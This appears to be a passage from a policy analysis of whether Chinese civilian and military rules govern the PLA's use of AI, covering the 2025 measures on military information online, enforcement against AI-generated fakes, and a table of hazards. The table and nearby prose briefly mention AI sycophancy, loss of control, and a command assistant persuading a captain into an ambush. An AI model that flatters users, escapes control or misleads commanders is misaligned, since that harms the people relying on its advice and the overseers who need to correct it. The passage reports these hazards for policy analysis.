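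Laws passed by the national legislature can bind civilians and soldiers, but some leave military details to the CMC. The Data Security Law requires the CMC to write separate measures, based on that law, for protecting military data. The Cybersecurity Law, which contains the legislature's new provision on AI ethics and risk monitoring, leaves the protection of military networks to the CMC. A civilian agency would therefore have a weak basis for using that provision to inspect a model on a military network.

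Civilian and military authorities can also make rules together. In September 2025, the State Council and the CMC published a regulation on military land. According to Xinhua's summary, it requires the armed forces to use land they already have before they seek more, and county governments to consult them on land-use plans. A CMC department exercises the CMC's right to use the land. The two bodies could also write a joint regulation on military AI. It could require companies to disclose how they trained a model, require military units to test the model, and let a CMC department reject it.

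The CMC publicizes some rules for its troops. In 2014, it issued guidelines on military information security that called for domestically made software, protection of core data and a crackdown on leaks, according to China Daily's *China issues guidelines to enhance military info security* (2014). CSIS has translated an interview in which leaders of the CMC's Political Work Department explained a regulation on Party building in the military.

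The land regulation requires approval for certain transactions under "CMC provisions" that Xinhua's summary does not describe. The PLA could also have internal rules on AI that outsiders have never seen, so failing to find a published military rule on AI does not prove that none exists.

Proposals in the military press offer a little indirect evidence that the PLA had no rule that worked well. In November 2026, Sheng, Liang and Song called in *PLA Daily* for stability standards and for test results to be a condition of use. They would have had less reason to do so if such a rule already existed, but they may have wanted to strengthen an existing rule, or not have known about one that applied to another service.

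An armed force can publish such rules without revealing how its weapons work. In January 2026, the US Marine Corps made GenAI.mil its default platform for general-purpose generative AI. Smith (2026), in *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform*, reports that users may not enter classified data, must verify the output before using it in official products, and remain accountable for the result. These rules address both the lieutenant's mistakes, trusting a summary and pasting in a secret. Secrecy is therefore a weaker reason to withhold rules on office chatbots than to withhold rules on autonomous weapons.

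### The 2025 measures on military information online

Ten civilian and military bodies issued the Measures for Managing the Dissemination of Military Information on the Internet in January 2025, and the measures took effect on 1 March. *China's New Rules for Publishing Military Information Online* (Chang, 2025) lists the issuers, which include the CAC, the Ministry of State Security and two CMC bodies (the Political Work Department and the Political and Legal Affairs Commission). *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead* (Hope, 2025) explains that measures of this kind are binding but rank below laws and administrative regulations.

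The rules apply to anyone in China who takes part in spreading military information online, according to China Media Project. The wording is broad enough to cover military units and serving soldiers as well as civilian enthusiasts. Platforms must verify and mark military accounts, and providers of military information need editors with political, military and secrecy training. Civilian and military authorities jointly carry out routine inspections and random checks.

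Jiang (2025), in *China unveils rules on dissemination of military information*, divides the information into one category that the authorities encourage and two that they prohibit:

- **Encouraged.** Posts may publicize the decisions of the Party and the CMC, the military's achievements and the heroism of its members.
- **Harmful.** Posts may not defame the Party's leadership of the military, attack defense policy or turn the public against the armed forces.
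- **Secret or unpublished.** Posts may not reveal such things as troop movements, the performance of weapons or how engineers test them.

None of these four accounts describes a clause on generated content, though the full text may contain one. The prohibitions they describe depend mostly on what a post conveys, so a generated video that defames the army would break them just as an edited photograph would. Chang also lists a ban on altering military songs, films and television dramas to disparage the armed forces, and a common use of AI video tools is close to what this ban covers.

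The authorities do act against AI-generated content. In June 2026, a PLA media outlet disclosed cases that included an AI-generated war correspondent at the front, an invented story about a pregnant military widow, and spoof videos of the Defense Ministry's spokesperson. The accounts were penalized, according to Global Times' *PLA media exposes AI-generated military disinformation with online accounts penalized*. A fake war correspondent could mislead people during a crisis, while the spoofs mainly embarrassed an official.

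In October 2026, the CAC, the veterans ministry and the same two CMC bodies began a two-month campaign against improper military content. United Daily News reports that *PLA Daily* described the campaign as a way of carrying out the 2025 measures. The notice, which etnet reproduces, lists ten targets. Only one mentions AI, in connection with fabricated dramas, tragic stories and spoof videos about the military. Another covers sensitive details such as the location of bases, unit designations and operations. Most of the rest concern profiteering, impersonation, vulgarity or gossip about military life.

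These rules apply to soldiers only when they spread information online. They would not cover a case where an AI assistant on a closed network gives a commander a false assessment of an enemy unit, because nobody has published it. They would apply if an officer then posted the assessment.

The rules may also make AI failures harder to discover. An engineer who posted that a new drone had failed a test could break the ban on unpublished information about weapons, even if the post was accurate. Chang expects the rules to leave outside analysts with less information about the PLA's progress and setbacks. *PLA Daily* can still print approved criticism, but without independent reports, it is harder for readers to judge how serious the problems are.

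### Political reliability inside the PLA

Wang and colleagues note a lack of PLA writing on politically reliable AI, even though civilian rules penalize AI output that defames the PLA or damages its image. They call for research on whether the PLA can safely assume that its own systems meet political requirements.

The assumption would be reasonable for a model whose Chinese developer had trained it to pass the filing tests, though later military training could change its answers. It would be much riskier for a model based on Llama. Gao and colleagues called for regular checks, so at least some specialists outside the PLA did not take reliability for granted.

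The gap may also arise partly because the 16 journals Wang and colleagues searched are mostly technical, while the CMC's Political Work Department handles propaganda and ideology. Hope cites a 2021 article in *Military Journalist* that called for rules on military information online and used the exact title that the ten bodies adopted almost four years later. A search of engineering journals would not have found that debate. Officials who study political content may likewise publish their work on AI elsewhere or not at all.

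### Which hazards have a binding rule

The table compares the hazards that Chinese writers and officials name with the published duties discussed so far. It cannot include unpublished military regulations or the terms of defense contracts.

| Hazard | Where Chinese sources voice it | Published binding duty | Does that duty govern the PLA's internal AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | Military journals, *PLA Daily*, TC260 | Public services must take steps to improve accuracy | No |
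| Sycophancy | *PLA Daily* | Human-like companion services may not please users excessively | No |
| Escalation | Military and foreign-policy journals, *PLA Daily*, diplomatic papers | None in the civilian AI rules | No |
| Loss of control | Xi, the Defense Ministry, TC260, *PLA Daily* | No test for public services; ethics reviews may cover some highly autonomous systems | None established |
| Forbidden content | CAC, Ministry of State Security, CMC political bodies | Interim Measures, Deep Synthesis Provisions and 2025 military information measures | Only when someone spreads the output online |
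| Leaked secrets | Ministry of State Security, CMC, military researchers | Secrecy laws and 2025 military information measures | They bind the people who handle secrets, whether or not they use AI |

The published duties that most clearly apply to soldiers cover forbidden content and leaked secrets. Both concern information that gets out, so a unit could comply fully while using a model that gives bad advice.

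The rules on human-like chatbots also protect military secrets. According to United Daily News, five civilian agencies issued the rules, which prohibit content that induces users to reveal state secrets. This would include a companion chatbot getting a conscript to reveal where his ship is going. The rules don't cover command assistants used inside the military, even if one persuades a captain to sail into an ambush.

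China's UN papers and its officials call for human control of weapon systems. The table omits these statements from the column on binding duties because an officer could not cite them as a domestic rule requiring him to stop an attack.

### Separate jurisdiction

The simplest explanation for the pattern is that the CMC, rather than civilian agencies, regulates the armed forces. This fits the list of agencies that issued the Interim Measures and the clauses that leave military data and networks to the CMC. It also explains why the CAC's rules for chatbots do not cover drones.

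The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of what kind of organization uses them. It does so partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The exclusion therefore does not show that European armies have no rules on AI, just as the limited scope of the Interim Measures does not show that the PLA has none.

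The EU exclusion, however, depends on a system's purpose, while Article 2 of the Interim Measures depends on its audience. If a private company uses AI only to rank its own job applicants, the EU law covers the system as high-risk because it can affect people's careers, but the Interim Measures do not cover a generative model used internally for the same work. A chatbot that a military newspaper offered to its readers would fit the Chinese definition even though a military organization ran it. Article 2 also exempts civilian companies' internal use of generative AI, so it is poor evidence of special treatment for the PLA.

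Jurisdiction cannot fully explain why the published measures discussed here include no joint rule on testing military AI. The land regulation and the 2025 measures show that the two sides can make joint rules when they want to. There may simply not have been enough time since a testing rule was proposed. If one took as long to follow Sheng, Liang and Song's proposal as the information measures took to follow the 2021 article, it would not appear until mid-2030.

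### Priority for public opinion

China's leaders may also care more about what the public sees than about how a military system performs. This would explain why the CAC and the CMC cooperated on military information in particular. The 2025 measures require online channels to follow official "public opinion guidance" and to maintain the military's good image. When the measures were released, Defense Ministry spokesman Wu Qian said they would provide "strong online public opinion support" for the PLA's 2027 goals, according to Jiang. The October campaign also fits this explanation, since many of its targets related to conduct and reputation.

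Civilian rule-making has the same emphasis. A draft revision of China's general rules for internet services would require AI training material to fit the Core Socialist Values and generated content to carry labels. Public comment closed in August 2026, according to United Daily News. As of later that month, the government had not announced that it had adopted the draft.

The information rules also protect real military secrets. In October 2025, the CAC announced action against accounts that sold footage of military operations and books meant for internal circulation, according to China Daily's *Top internet watchdog cracks whip on defamatory military-related posts*. An enemy could use that material whatever the Chinese public thought of it. The action also targeted some ordinary crimes that most governments would pursue, such as posing as a soldier to commit fraud.

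Published enforcement also gives a biased picture of official priorities. The authorities have reason to announce penalties for fake videos, because they want to deter other users, but much less reason to announce that a targeting program failed a test. So although public opinion is a good explanation for the existing joint rules, those rules cannot show how much effort the CMC puts into testing weapons in private.

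### Deliberate military freedom

China might instead be leaving military AI without published limits on purpose, so that the PLA can adopt it faster. Its conduct abroad gives this some support. China would ban only a narrow class of autonomous weapons and declined to endorse the A Coruña principles. When Google relaxed its limits on military AI in 2025, a PLA social media account warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box", according to Wang and colleagues. These actions are consistent with China wanting limits on its rivals but not on itself.

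The domestic rules provide less support. If the PLA had won a deliberate exemption from the Interim Measures, one might expect Article 2 to mention it, but the article names only organizations that the government had economic or scientific reasons to encourage. Some PLA researchers also want restrictions. Morris and Gao summarize work by PLA-affiliated researchers who are generally optimistic about AI's effect on deterrence but still call for new arms control mechanisms to limit escalation.

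Separate jurisdiction best explains the boundary of the Interim Measures, and concern for public opinion helps explain where civilian and military authorities have acted together across it. The authorities may also have deliberately left weapons free of such rules, but showing this would require evidence about choices inside the Central Military Commission (CMC). A record of the commission rejecting a proposed testing requirement because it would slow adoption would be strong evidence. An officer who posted such a record could be punished under the 2025 measures.
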